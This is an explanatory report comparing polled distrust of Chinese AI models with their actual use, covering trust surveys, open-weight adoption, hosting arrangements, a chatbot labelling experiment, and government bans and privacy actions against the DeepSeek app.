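# Stated Distrust and Actual Use of AI Models from Rival Nations

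## How trust in a foreign AI model is asked about and how its use is counted

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come mostly from companies in the United States and China. The two governments treat each other as strategic competitors, so someone in either country who uses the other's model is using a rival's technology. Many people say they are wary of doing so. The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. Chinese models ranked tenth for trust, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported in *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. Their net trust, the percentage who trust them minus the percentage who distrust them, was −8, compared with +16 for American models.

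Among AI models that companies publish for anyone to download and adapt, programmers have shifted sharply towards Chinese ones, even though the public says it distrusts them. In *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of these published models, Chinese ones account for 70% of new adaptations by other people in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. They also received more than 70% of the traffic to published models on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models, up from 2.8% fourteen months earlier. The OpenRouter figure leaves out models whose makers keep them private, such as the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is far from a measure of their share of all AI use.

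Both sets of numbers can be right. Whether they conflict depends on what a "user" of a Chinese model is doing, which varies a good deal.

### Weights, derivatives and tokens

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer's software adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. American laboratories generally keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist whom Krywko (2026) interviewed for *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, warns against confusing this with open source, which would also require enough code and information for outsiders to study how the developer made the model. Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, that most models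 called "open" do not meet that standard. Someone who downloads a typical Chinese model gets the complete model but little information about its training data.

People who have a model's weights can modify the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data for a particular purpose, as a hospital might do with medical notes. They can also merge it with another model or compress it to fit on a laptop. Each resulting model is a derivative of the original. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had more than 100,000 derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Luong.

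Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so it doesn't require the other model's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a set of smaller ones, some of which were built from Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Those models have American weights modified by training on a Chinese model's answers, and it is hard to say whether someone who distrusts "Chinese models" should distrust them too.

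Use can be counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Token counts measure how much text a model reads and writes, and companies charge by the token. These counts give some users far more weight than others, because a programming tool that reads thousands of files uses far more tokens than a person asking for a recipe. Download counts don't show how much a model is used, since one downloaded copy may serve a million people or none. Counts of app users come closest to counting people, but they miss anyone who uses the model through another product.

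### Four ways to use a foreign model

The simplest way to use a foreign model is through the developer's own app. Someone who installs DeepSeek's chatbot sends each question to the company in Hangzhou. DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China, and that it may use what they type to train its models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that European users' data go straight to servers in China, with no European company in between. DeepSeek also runs the model and can change it at any time.

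Developers also sell access through a paid interface, or API, which lets another company's program send text to the model and get text back. A translation app, for example, may send its users' text to DeepSeek this way. Under the terms that DeepSeek (2025) set for this service, the company could modify or suspend it, and promised notice if a change might affect its customers' rights. The app's maker had to tell its own users how it handled their personal data, and needed a legal basis for passing the data on. The terms also barred the maker from using the name "DeepSeek" without permission, which gave it a good reason to keep the name off its product. DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) replaced these terms in April 2026.

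Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run it without the developer's help, and whoever runs it, the host, receives the user's data. In February 2026 Amazon's cloud division announced, in *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), that its customers could use models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Amazon promises not to share customers' prompts or the models' answers with the companies that made the models. Customers have to trust Amazon to keep that promise, but the developers cannot change Amazon's copies of their models. A firm that wants more assurance can run a model on its own machines, so that no outsider needs to receive its data.

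Landay is less comfortable with this. He says that because outsiders cannot examine how the developer made the model, we might not know "if they phone home in some ways with our data". Weights alone cannot open a network connection, so data would have to leak through the software that runs them or through tools that the host lets the model use. A careful host can check both. It is harder to check what the developer trained into the weights, and running the model at home does not remove it.

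A model's origin is hardest to see when a derivative of it is built into another company's product. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's researchers explain that they chose Kimi K2.5, by Moonshot AI of Beijing, as their base. They trained it further on a large body of text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, which means letting the model attempt programming tasks and rewarding success. As eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, the launch materials did not name Kimi and presented Composer 2 as Cursor's own new model. Users on launch day could not have learned from Cursor's announcement that they were using a Chinese model. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted, Moonshot congratulated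 Cursor and said that it reached Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under a commercial agreement. Under that arrangement, no programmer's code needed to go to Moonshot.

| Way of use | Who receives the data | Who can change the model | Does the user know its origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Developer's paid interface, inside another company's app | The app's maker and the developer | The developer | Only if the app's maker says so |
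| Copy run by another host | The host | The host | The customer who picks it does; the customer's own users may not |
| Derivative inside a product | The product's maker and its host | The product's maker | Only if the product's maker says so |

### Why Chinese laboratories publish weights

Chinese laboratories give away models that are expensive to make partly because they are short of computing power. Moonshot unveiled a much larger model, Kimi K3, on July 17, 2026, and three days later stopped taking new subscribers because it could not serve them all, while still planning to publish K3's weights. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing lets a company use computing capacity "that other people have invested in and built up". American hosts such as Amazon run the model on their own chips, so it reaches more users than its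 developer could serve. US export controls have limited Chinese access to advanced chips since 2022, which makes this approach more attractive, though Chan doesn't think they fully explain it. Moonshot can also keep selling subscriptions and paid access after others begin hosting K3.

Price adds to the appeal. According to Luong, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 and had the same score on a widely used index of model ability. Some Chinese provinces have also offered to cut data centres' power bills by as much as half, and Beijing subsidises access to models within China. Luong leaves open whether all this reflects a strategic preference or an adaptation to having fewer chips.

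China's policy on open-weight models could change. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this as a sign that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two aims. If Beijing turned against open weights, new releases would stop, but nobody could recall the copies already on servers abroad.

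### Three explanations for the gap

Economists distinguish a stated preference, which is what people say when asked, from a revealed preference, which is inferred from what they choose. The inference only works if the person actually chose and knew what the options were. For example, a programmer's use of Composer 2 in its first days showed a liking for that model, but not an attitude toward China.

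**The people who say they distrust a model may not be the people who choose it.** Suppose a pollster questions 1,000 people, and 400 say they distrust Chinese models. Three of the other 600 are software developers who each choose a Chinese model for an app, and 300 of the 400 distrusters use those apps. The poll would show 40% distrust, while a count of users would show that three quarters of the distrusters use a Chinese model. Nobody has acted against their own answer, because the 300 did not choose a model and the three developers never said they distrusted one. A count of the model host's paying customers would include only the three developers.

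Model choice seems to depend heavily on who is choosing. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for papers whose authors had used a language model in the research itself. Papers that relied on a single family of models are the most informative, because their authors had to pick one. In 2026, after statistical adjustment, 37.1% of such papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, against 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models the gap was small and in the opposite direction, 15.0% against 18.5%. Papers from Chinese institutions were about a quarter of the 2026 sample but accounted for 44% of the rise in open-weight use since 2023. Part of the apparent worldwide adoption of Chinese models is therefore adoption by Chinese researchers, but some researchers with no visible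 link to China also chose these models when American and European alternatives were available. Scientists are an unusual group, though, and Dunivin could not tell whether those who chose a Chinese model such as Qwen distrusted it.

**People can distrust a foreign AI company's app and still use its model.** A bank might forbid its staff to install the DeepSeek app, because the app sends data to China, but run DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. That policy is consistent, but poll questions rarely allow for it. When Public First asked people whose models they trusted, they put their own country's first, The Next Web reported. A respondent asked about "Chinese models" has to decide whether the question concerns the Chinese government, an app, censorship or the quality of the answers.

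Whether a survey finds distrust of a foreign model can depend on which kind of trust it asks about. In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced 403 American adults to a new chatbot. Half read that it was "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and half that it was "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one, but everyone got the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the conversation, participants rated their trust in the chatbot's competence ("functionality trust") and in its good intentions and honesty ("human-like trust"). Participants rated the "Chinese" chatbot lower on intentions and honesty by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect, but rated the two the same on competence. Companies choosing a model to write code presumably care mostly about competence, while someone answering a general question about trust may well be thinking of intentions.

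**The same person acts against a stated view.** Privacy researchers have argued for over two decades about the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about their data and then give it away for little or nothing. Chen, in *Data Privacy and Digital Demand*, lists surveys and experiments that found this pattern and notes that there is little agreement about what it means.

In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 3,108 undergraduates signed up to receive $100 in Bitcoin. Each had to choose a digital wallet to hold the money, and the wallets differed in how well they protected privacy. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) compares what the students said about privacy with what they did. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which one students chose, often against their stated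 preferences. Offering some students a pizza in return for friends' e-mail addresses sharply cut the share who protected their friends' privacy. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up their data. Telling them more about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated views.

AI models present a similar choice, with a stronger inducement than a pizza: a free app at the top of a download chart, or a model at a quarter of the price. But the study's participants were students at one university choosing Bitcoin wallets, and nobody asked them about a foreign government. It is also fair to object to calling such behaviour a paradox, because answering a survey question about privacy or trust doesn't require giving anything up. Someone can sincerely distrust DeepSeek but still use it for a question about Excel formulas, judging that the question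 gives nothing away. Their distrust would still affect their behaviour when they had something worth hiding.

The chatbot experiment suggests that stated distrust may have little effect on how far a chatbot persuades people. After the ratings, each participant debated a contested topic with the chatbot, which argued against their view. Participants moved towards the chatbot's side, from 25.4 to 35.8 on a 100-point scale, and those who thought it was Chinese moved about as far as those who thought it was American. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. However, Liu and colleagues assigned the chatbots, so the experiment measured persuasion and not which model participants would have chosen. Showing that people act against their own stated view of Chinese models would take a poll answer and a usage record from the same person. Public First has poll answers from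 18,000 members of the public, while OpenRouter has usage records for its own customers, who are mostly programmers.

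## What surveys say about trust in Chinese and American models

In June 2026, Public First reported a net trust of −8 for Chinese models across 15 very different countries, which GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists. Eight are advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and seven are emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). The figure therefore doesn't measure Western distrust alone.

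A net score gives only the difference between trust and distrust, so a score of −8 could come from 10% trust and 18% distrust or from 40% and 48%. The Next Web describes opinion on Chinese models as split between strong trust and strong distrust, so both shares were probably fairly large. It also reports that 19% of non-Americans did not trust American models. If the score of +16 for American models also holds outside the United States, about 35% of non-Americans trusted them and 46% took neither side.

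Leaving China out of the poll probably lowered the score for Chinese models a little. People tend to trust their own country's models most, and the poll included Americans and Japanese, who could rate theirs. If China had been a sixteenth country with the same weight as the others, and its people had given Chinese models +60, the score would still have been negative, at about −4 instead of −8.

*China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, reports that Japanese models scored highest, at +22. No Japanese chatbot is nearly as popular abroad as ChatGPT, so most of the people who rated Japanese models favorably had probably never used one, and I would guess they were rating Japan instead.

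Answers about Chinese models presumably owe a good deal to feelings about China in the same way.

Respondents' lack of trust in Chinese models did not come from a belief that the models were bad. In 11 of the 15 countries, more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*, Politico). In Germany, only 23% thought the United States was ahead. The Next Web reports a "clear majority" for China in all 11 countries, but Chen puts the share in Canada, Britain and France at 40% or more, so in some places China probably had the largest share without a majority.

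### Using a model while distrusting it

Public First also asked people which models they used. The Next Web reports that most of those who said they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If that was also true of the 19% of non-Americans who distrusted American models, at least about one in ten non-American respondents distrusted these models and used one anyway.

This is better evidence than a comparison of two separate surveys because the same people answered both questions. It still depends on what they remembered and were willing to report, and someone who reports using a model may have used it very little. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers six countries, where 34% of people had used generative AI in the previous week and 22% had used ChatGPT. Many users of even the four most popular systems had tried them only once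 or twice or used them about once a month.

The finding also covers American models, which most people come across first. A Canadian who wants to avoid American models has to look for an alternative, but can avoid DeepSeek by not installing it. So it would be a mistake to assume that most people who distrust Chinese models also use them.

Some Americans also use AI despite distrusting it, although ChatGPT is a domestic product for them. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents surveys by the American polling firm Morning Consult. On May 6, 2026, 63% of the 1,048 adults surveyed said they trusted AI in general "a little" or "not at all". In April, 49% of American adults said they used AI chatbots, up from 31% in May 2024. Those two shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of adults must belong to both groups, and the true overlap could be much larger. It likely includes many young adults.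 Generation Z gave AI brands the lowest net trust of any American generation, while in the Reuters Institute's six countries 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used generative AI in the previous week, against 20% of those aged 55 and over.

In a 2025 survey of American adults by the University of South Carolina, lack of trust was the main reason people gave for avoiding ChatGPT. The survey also found that DeepSeek's launch had not significantly changed which assistants Americans used, and 83% of AI users still used ChatGPT.

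### Trust in a brand

Morning Consult asks respondents whether they trust a named company or product to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all". They can also say that they don't know or have no opinion. In the table below, trust combines the first two answers and distrust combines the next two, for American adults in March and April 2026. The last column shows the share of adults who had used each company's chatbot, from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, as reported by The Next Web (2026).

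| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Distrust among those with an opinion | Have used its chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 30% | 17% |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 17% | 9% | 73% | 35% | 6% |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 32% | 23% | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 44% | 14% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% | no figure |
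| xAI (Grok) | 9% | 11% | 80% | 55% | 8% |

In Morning Consult's polling, more than two thirds of Americans had no opinion of DeepSeek, over a year after its app became famous. Only 16% distrusted DeepSeek, compared with 23% for OpenAI, but far fewer people had an opinion of DeepSeek (32%, compared with 55% for OpenAI). Among people with an opinion, 50% distrusted DeepSeek and 42% distrusted OpenAI. This eight-point gap is small but probably real. Morning Consult interviews at least 700 people a month about each brand, and with two months of interviews at that minimum, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points.

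The gap is also small compared with the differences among American companies. Among people with an opinion, distrust ranged from 28% for Gemini to 55% for Elon Musk's xAI, and DeepSeek fell within that range. Some of the distrust of DeepSeek may well come from its being Chinese, but American brands can be distrusted as much. DeepSeek's net trust fell 1.5 points over the previous year, slightly less than OpenAI's, which fell 2.2.

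People with an opinion of DeepSeek are probably not typical, since they have at least heard of the company and some have probably tried the app. Someone who has never heard of it can answer "no opinion" to Morning Consult but can still react to a question about "Chinese models". This may partly explain why Chinese models scored below zero with Public First while DeepSeek scored about zero in the United States. The two polls also covered different countries, so they are only loosely comparable.

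Brands with more users weren't always more trusted either. OpenAI makes the most widely used chatbot in the table, but Americans trusted the company less than Google, Microsoft or Meta, whose AI products far fewer of them had used.

Morning Consult's widest comparison outside the United States is for ChatGPT. Its net trust across 28 countries ranged from +80.4 in Nigeria and +72.5 in India down to +3.0 in Canada. Its score in Russia, whose government treats the United States as a rival, was +12.7, slightly above Britain's +11.2 and well above Australia's +6.7. Distrust of American AI does not simply follow relations between governments, since Canada and Australia, both American allies, were at the bottom of the list.

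### Trust in a government as regulator

In September 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster published a story much more favorable to Beijing, *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (CGTN, 2026). It reported a genuine Pew result about which governments people trusted to regulate AI, not whose models they trusted. A person might believe that Beijing keeps its AI companies firmly under control and, for that reason, not want to confide in a Chinese chatbot.

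*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 37 countries. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). Across seven middle-income countries where Pew asked about regulation, the median share of people who trusted China was 43%, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. China ranked first in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Pew asked the question in 12 places, about a third of those surveyed, according to CGTN.

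A year earlier, Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reported that the median shares trusting each to regulate AI effectively across 25 countries were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China, while 60% said they did not trust China to do so. Most of the apparent rise in trust in China, from 27% to 43% in a year, could come from a change in the countries surveyed. The countries surveyed in 2025, listed in Pew's *How People Around the World View AI*, were mostly rich ones such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Sweden, and included none of the five places where China came first in 2026.

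Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, said that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year and had probably influenced answers about regulating AI. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026) surveyed some three dozen countries for *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* and found more favourable views of China than of the United States in most of them. Pew found in 2025 that people who viewed a country favourably were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Indonesians and South Africans, who viewed China more positively than the United States, also trusted China more on AI.

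In 19 of the 25 countries surveyed in 2025, younger adults trusted China as a regulator more than older adults did. Younger adults also use AI much more than older adults, so a poll of all adults will show more negative attitudes to China than a poll of weekly AI users. The difference may be small, though, and may not extend from trust in regulators to trust in models.

### What the wording changes

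Two polls of Americans, published within weeks of each other, gave opposite answers about which country leads in AI. Public First found that 51% of Americans put the United States ahead and 24% put China ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults surveyed between June 22 and 28, 12% said the United States was more advanced in developing AI and 36% said China was. Another 18% thought the two were equal, and 33% were not sure.

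Pew's extra answer options, "equal" and "not sure," can't explain the difference. They draw people away from both countries, so they could account for a lower American share, but the Chinese share was 12 points higher in Pew's survey. Something else must have differed, such as the exact wording, the preceding questions, or how each firm found its respondents. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. Chatbot users and non-users in Pew's survey were equally likely to think China was more advanced, at 36% each.

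Poll results can flip like this even on a question as simple as who is ahead, so a few points of net trust in one country's models deserve caution. Morning Consult's own figures also vary with the name in the question. Americans gave ChatGPT a net trust of +18 in the same spring that they gave its maker, OpenAI, +9. In April, ten leading AI brands, each rated separately, averaged +8.5. In May, when the question was whether "AI companies" could be trusted to use AI responsibly, the figure was −14. Opinions are unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks. It is easier to distrust a category than a product on one's own phone, and using AI responsibly is a harder test than doing the right thing, which was the standard in the April question.

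Question wording also seems to affect reported trust in governments. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country in that comparison. In Pew's 2025 survey, 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole 13-point gap, but "the government" and "the United States" probably bring different things to mind for many Americans.

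### Changing only the label

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst changed only the label on their chatbot, so they could separate the effect of its nationality from everything else people have heard about a model, which a poll can't do. The "Chinese" label lowered ratings of the chatbot's good intentions by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who read that the chatbot was American would rate it higher than one who read that it was Chinese about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean that the label had no effect. Most of the variation in trust between participants came from something other than the chatbot's nationality.

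The effect may be bigger outside the laboratory. "ZhengheAI" was an invented brand with no history, while DeepSeek has been in the news over data stored in China and government bans. Each participant also saw only one chatbot, whereas Public First asked people about several countries' models, which invites comparison. On the other hand, the participants were about to talk to the chatbot, and people may judge a product less by its country when they are about to use it than when they are answering a questionnaire. All the participants were American, so the effect could be quite different in Germany or India.

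### People who choose models for their work

In 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the quality, speed and price of AI models, asked people whether they were open to using Chinese models. 71% of respondents in the United States and 87% in the European Union said they were. More than half of those who were open to it would use a Chinese model only if somebody outside China hosted it, so at most about 35% of the American respondents and 43% of the European ones would have accepted a Chinese host.

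These percentages are far higher than the 16% of American adults who trust DeepSeek, but the two groups have little in common. Artificial Analysis writes for people who buy models or build products with them, and most of its respondents probably fit that description. They are likely to know what hosting is, to have compared prices, and to have a professional reason to keep their options open. They probably also earn more than average, and Laughlin found that Americans in the highest income group gave AI companies in general a net trust of +11, compared with −22 among those earning under $50,000. Being "open to using" a model is also a weaker commitment than trusting it, since a purchasing manager can be open to a supplier whom they intend to check carefully.

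The condition about hosting might appeal to the general public as well. More than three quarters of Public First's respondents said it was important to keep their data inside their own country. For a German, that concern applies to ChatGPT on American servers as much as to DeepSeek on Chinese ones, and hosting a Chinese model in Frankfurt would address it.

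## The DeepSeek app and the bans on it

DeepSeek's own app sends user data to China, but millions of people installed it in January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20 and made its chatbot free to use. By January 24 the app had passed a million downloads, according to Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025). China accounted for 35% of the iPhone downloads, and the United States was not the largest market in either Apple's or Google's app store. On January 26 the app was first on the US App Store, up from 31st, according to techcom.pages.dev's *DeepSeek displaces ChatGPT as the App Store's top app*.

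Visits to Chinese chatbot websites also jumped, from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025. Their share of visits to the 20 American and Chinese services in the data rose from 3% to 13%. These estimates, which cover visits from 135 countries, are from *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND.

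On January 24, before the app reached the top of the chart, the US Navy told service members not to use DeepSeek's model "in any capacity", at work or privately, citing security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers who advise government contractors, reports that the Pentagon began blocking DeepSeek on its networks on January 28. Defence staff had reportedly been using it on government devices for about two days.

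### Italy's order

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek a list of questions on January 28. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. It also argued that the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, did not apply to it. The Garante found that the website still worked for Italians who had already registered. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

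The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and the Garante decided that DeepSeek was doing so, whatever its plans. It found DeepSeek in breach because its privacy policy was in English only and gave no clear legal basis for each use of the data. The company also had no representative in the EU, stored the data in China without the required safeguards, and had not properly answered the Garante's questions. DeepSeek risked fines and a criminal penalty if it disobeyed the order, but Italians who opened the website broke no rule. The order covered everyone in Italy, but its effect depended on whether DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, complied.

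A year later, DeepSeek was adapting its service for Italy, the country it had said it would not enter. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, had opened a separate case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reported that DeepSeek agreed to settle the case by launching its first version for a single country. Its website was soon showing a longer warning in Italian, and in April AGCM (2026) still described these warnings as part of a service for Italian users. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* explains that DeepSeek got its Italian service back by making commitments on data protection. It is less clear whether the Garante formally lifted its order, but by 2026 it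 was not keeping Italians off the website.

### Bans on government equipment

Most of the other early measures applied only to governments' own staff, devices and networks. All of these date from 2025.

| Who issued the ban | Date | Who had to comply | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | January 24 | Service members | Use DeepSeek's model, for work or privately |
| US House of Representatives | About January 30 | House staff | Install it on House devices or use it for official work |
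| NASA | January 31 | NASA staff | Use it with NASA's data, or on government devices and networks |
| Texas | January 31 | State agencies and employees | Use Chinese AI apps, including DeepSeek, on state devices |
| Australia | February 4 | Federal government bodies | Install or use DeepSeek's products or web services on government systems |
| New York | February 10 | Users of state equipment | Use the app on state-managed devices and networks |
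| Virginia | February 11 | State staff, contractors, and anyone on state Wi-Fi | Download or use DeepSeek's applications |

These governments didn't need a new law because they were acting as employers and owners of the equipment. Their reasons varied. The House's administrators warned that criminals were using DeepSeek to spread malware. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas cited espionage by the Chinese Communist Party, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York cited surveillance and censorship. Censorship is an odd reason for a device ban, since receiving a censored answer doesn't leak information.

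Dawn's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on govt devices* (2025) reported that Stephanie Foster, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, concluded after a risk analysis that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk". She issued the ban under a security policy that government departments must follow. State-owned companies are only expected to treat that policy as good practice, according to Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025). The Victorian Government later issued its own *Administrative Guideline*, which applies to products that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly". That wording might cover a DeepSeek model inside another company's software.

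Taiwan's government also told its agencies not to use DeepSeek, on security grounds. The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025) lists Taiwan among the places that had acted against DeepSeek by June.

The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* still listed the Australian ban as current in 2026, along with a 2023 ban on TikTok. Governments seem slow to lift such bans, so the ones by the Navy, Texas and New York are probably still in force too. A federal removal order in 2026 went further for American civilian agencies.

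### Virginia's Executive Order 46

Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, signed Executive Order 46, *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology*, on February 11, 2025, using his powers under the state constitution and code. The title refers to DeepSeek's "artificial intelligence", but the rules are about apps.

State employees may not download or use DeepSeek's app, or any other app the company developed, on state-issued devices. There is an exception for public safety work, which the state's security secretary must certify. Contractors may not use the apps on equipment the state owns or leases, and nobody may use them over the state's wireless networks. Employees who already had the app had to delete it by February 12, the day after the signing.

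The Wi-Fi rule covers private phones only while they are connected to the state's network. A visitor to a state office who opens DeepSeek on her own phone breaks the order if she is on the office Wi-Fi, but not if she is using mobile data. An employee can use the app at home on her own phone. The order doesn't stop her from pasting in a document from work, because it restricts equipment and networks, not the state's data, though other Virginia rules on confidential records may well forbid that. NASA's memo banned using DeepSeek with NASA's information as well as on its devices.

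Youngkin gave four reasons:

- Researchers had found code in the app that could send login information to China Mobile, a state-owned company.
- The iPhone app switched off a protection that stops apps from sending data unencrypted.
- DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of sensitive information, including chat histories.
- In tests by Cisco, an American network equipment company, the model had failed to block a single harmful prompt.

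The first three problems are faults in DeepSeek's app or servers, so people can avoid them by not using the app. The Cisco result is about the model itself, which would be just as easy to trick on Amazon's computers. Youngkin's order doesn't clearly cover a copy of the model that another company hosts, since that company's software is not an application "developed by" DeepSeek. The order fits fairly well if his concern was where the data went, but it misses most of the ways of using the model if his concern was how it behaves.

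The order has no end date and applies until a governor amends or rescinds it.

### South Korea's suspension

South Korea was the only one of these countries where a regulator got the app removed from stores and it returned within months. The Personal Information Protection Commission began an inspection soon after the app's launch, and DeepSeek agreed to pause new downloads from Saturday, February 15. PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* reported that people who already had the app could keep using it, and that DeepSeek was still available on personal computers. According to GDN Online, DeepSeek conceded that it had failed to consider some of the country's data-protection rules.

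The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had been sending the text of users' prompts, along with device and network information, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it did this to improve the user experience and told the commission that it had stopped sending prompts on April 10. The commission also found that DeepSeek claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but had no way of checking users' ages.

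The commission recommended, under South Korea's privacy law, that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had passed to Volcano and appoint a representative in the country. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would have the force of an official order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek accepted some of them, published a privacy policy in Korean, and resumed downloads on April 28, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The suspension lasted about ten weeks and led DeepSeek to make real changes, which the device bans were not designed to do.

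### Berlin's request to Apple and Google

In Germany, Meike Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), tried to have the app removed but could not remove it herself. She argued that DeepSeek was breaking Article 46 of the GDPR. The EU has never recognised China's data protection as equivalent to its own, so a company that sends Europeans' data there has to provide safeguards. Kamp's office was not convinced that DeepSeek had effective ones, because Chinese authorities have wide powers to access data that Chinese companies hold. On May 6, 2025 she asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop the transfers or meet the legal conditions for them, but it did none of these.

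On June 27 she reported the app to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on illegal content online. Anyone can file such a notice, and the platform must review it, but the platform decides whether to remove the content. In August the app was still available. Google had said that it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not responded, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

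So a German regulator had found DeepSeek in breach of the law, but Germany had not banned it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that Kamp's method would leave Apple and Google to judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app might count as illegal in one EU country and legal in another. That is a fair worry, but DeepSeek has no office in the EU, so a fine would have been hard to collect, and the app stores were among the few parties Kamp could reach.

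### Use before and after the bans

South Korea has the best data for testing whether bans reduced use, because the analytics firm IGAWorks counted DeepSeek's daily users there. According to Bloomingbit, use peaked at 191,556 people on January 28, then fell to 132,781 on January 29, 96,751 on January 30 and 74,688 by February 4. Ministries and large companies were stepping up their blocks around February 4, but about four fifths of the fall had happened by January 30. The Asia Business Daily reported in *With Government and Companies Spreading 'Deepfake Alert'... User Numbers Plummet* that new installations dropped from 171,257 to 20,452 over the same week. Both use and new installations had therefore fallen sharply before the suspension of February 15.

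The timing suggests that many people tried the app out of curiosity and then lost interest. The newspaper attributes the decline to warnings from government and companies, which is also possible, since warnings can reduce use before a formal block takes effect. Someone who deleted the app on January 30 after reading about servers in China would have acted on distrust without any ban. Daily totals don't distinguish users who left out of distrust from those who lost interest.

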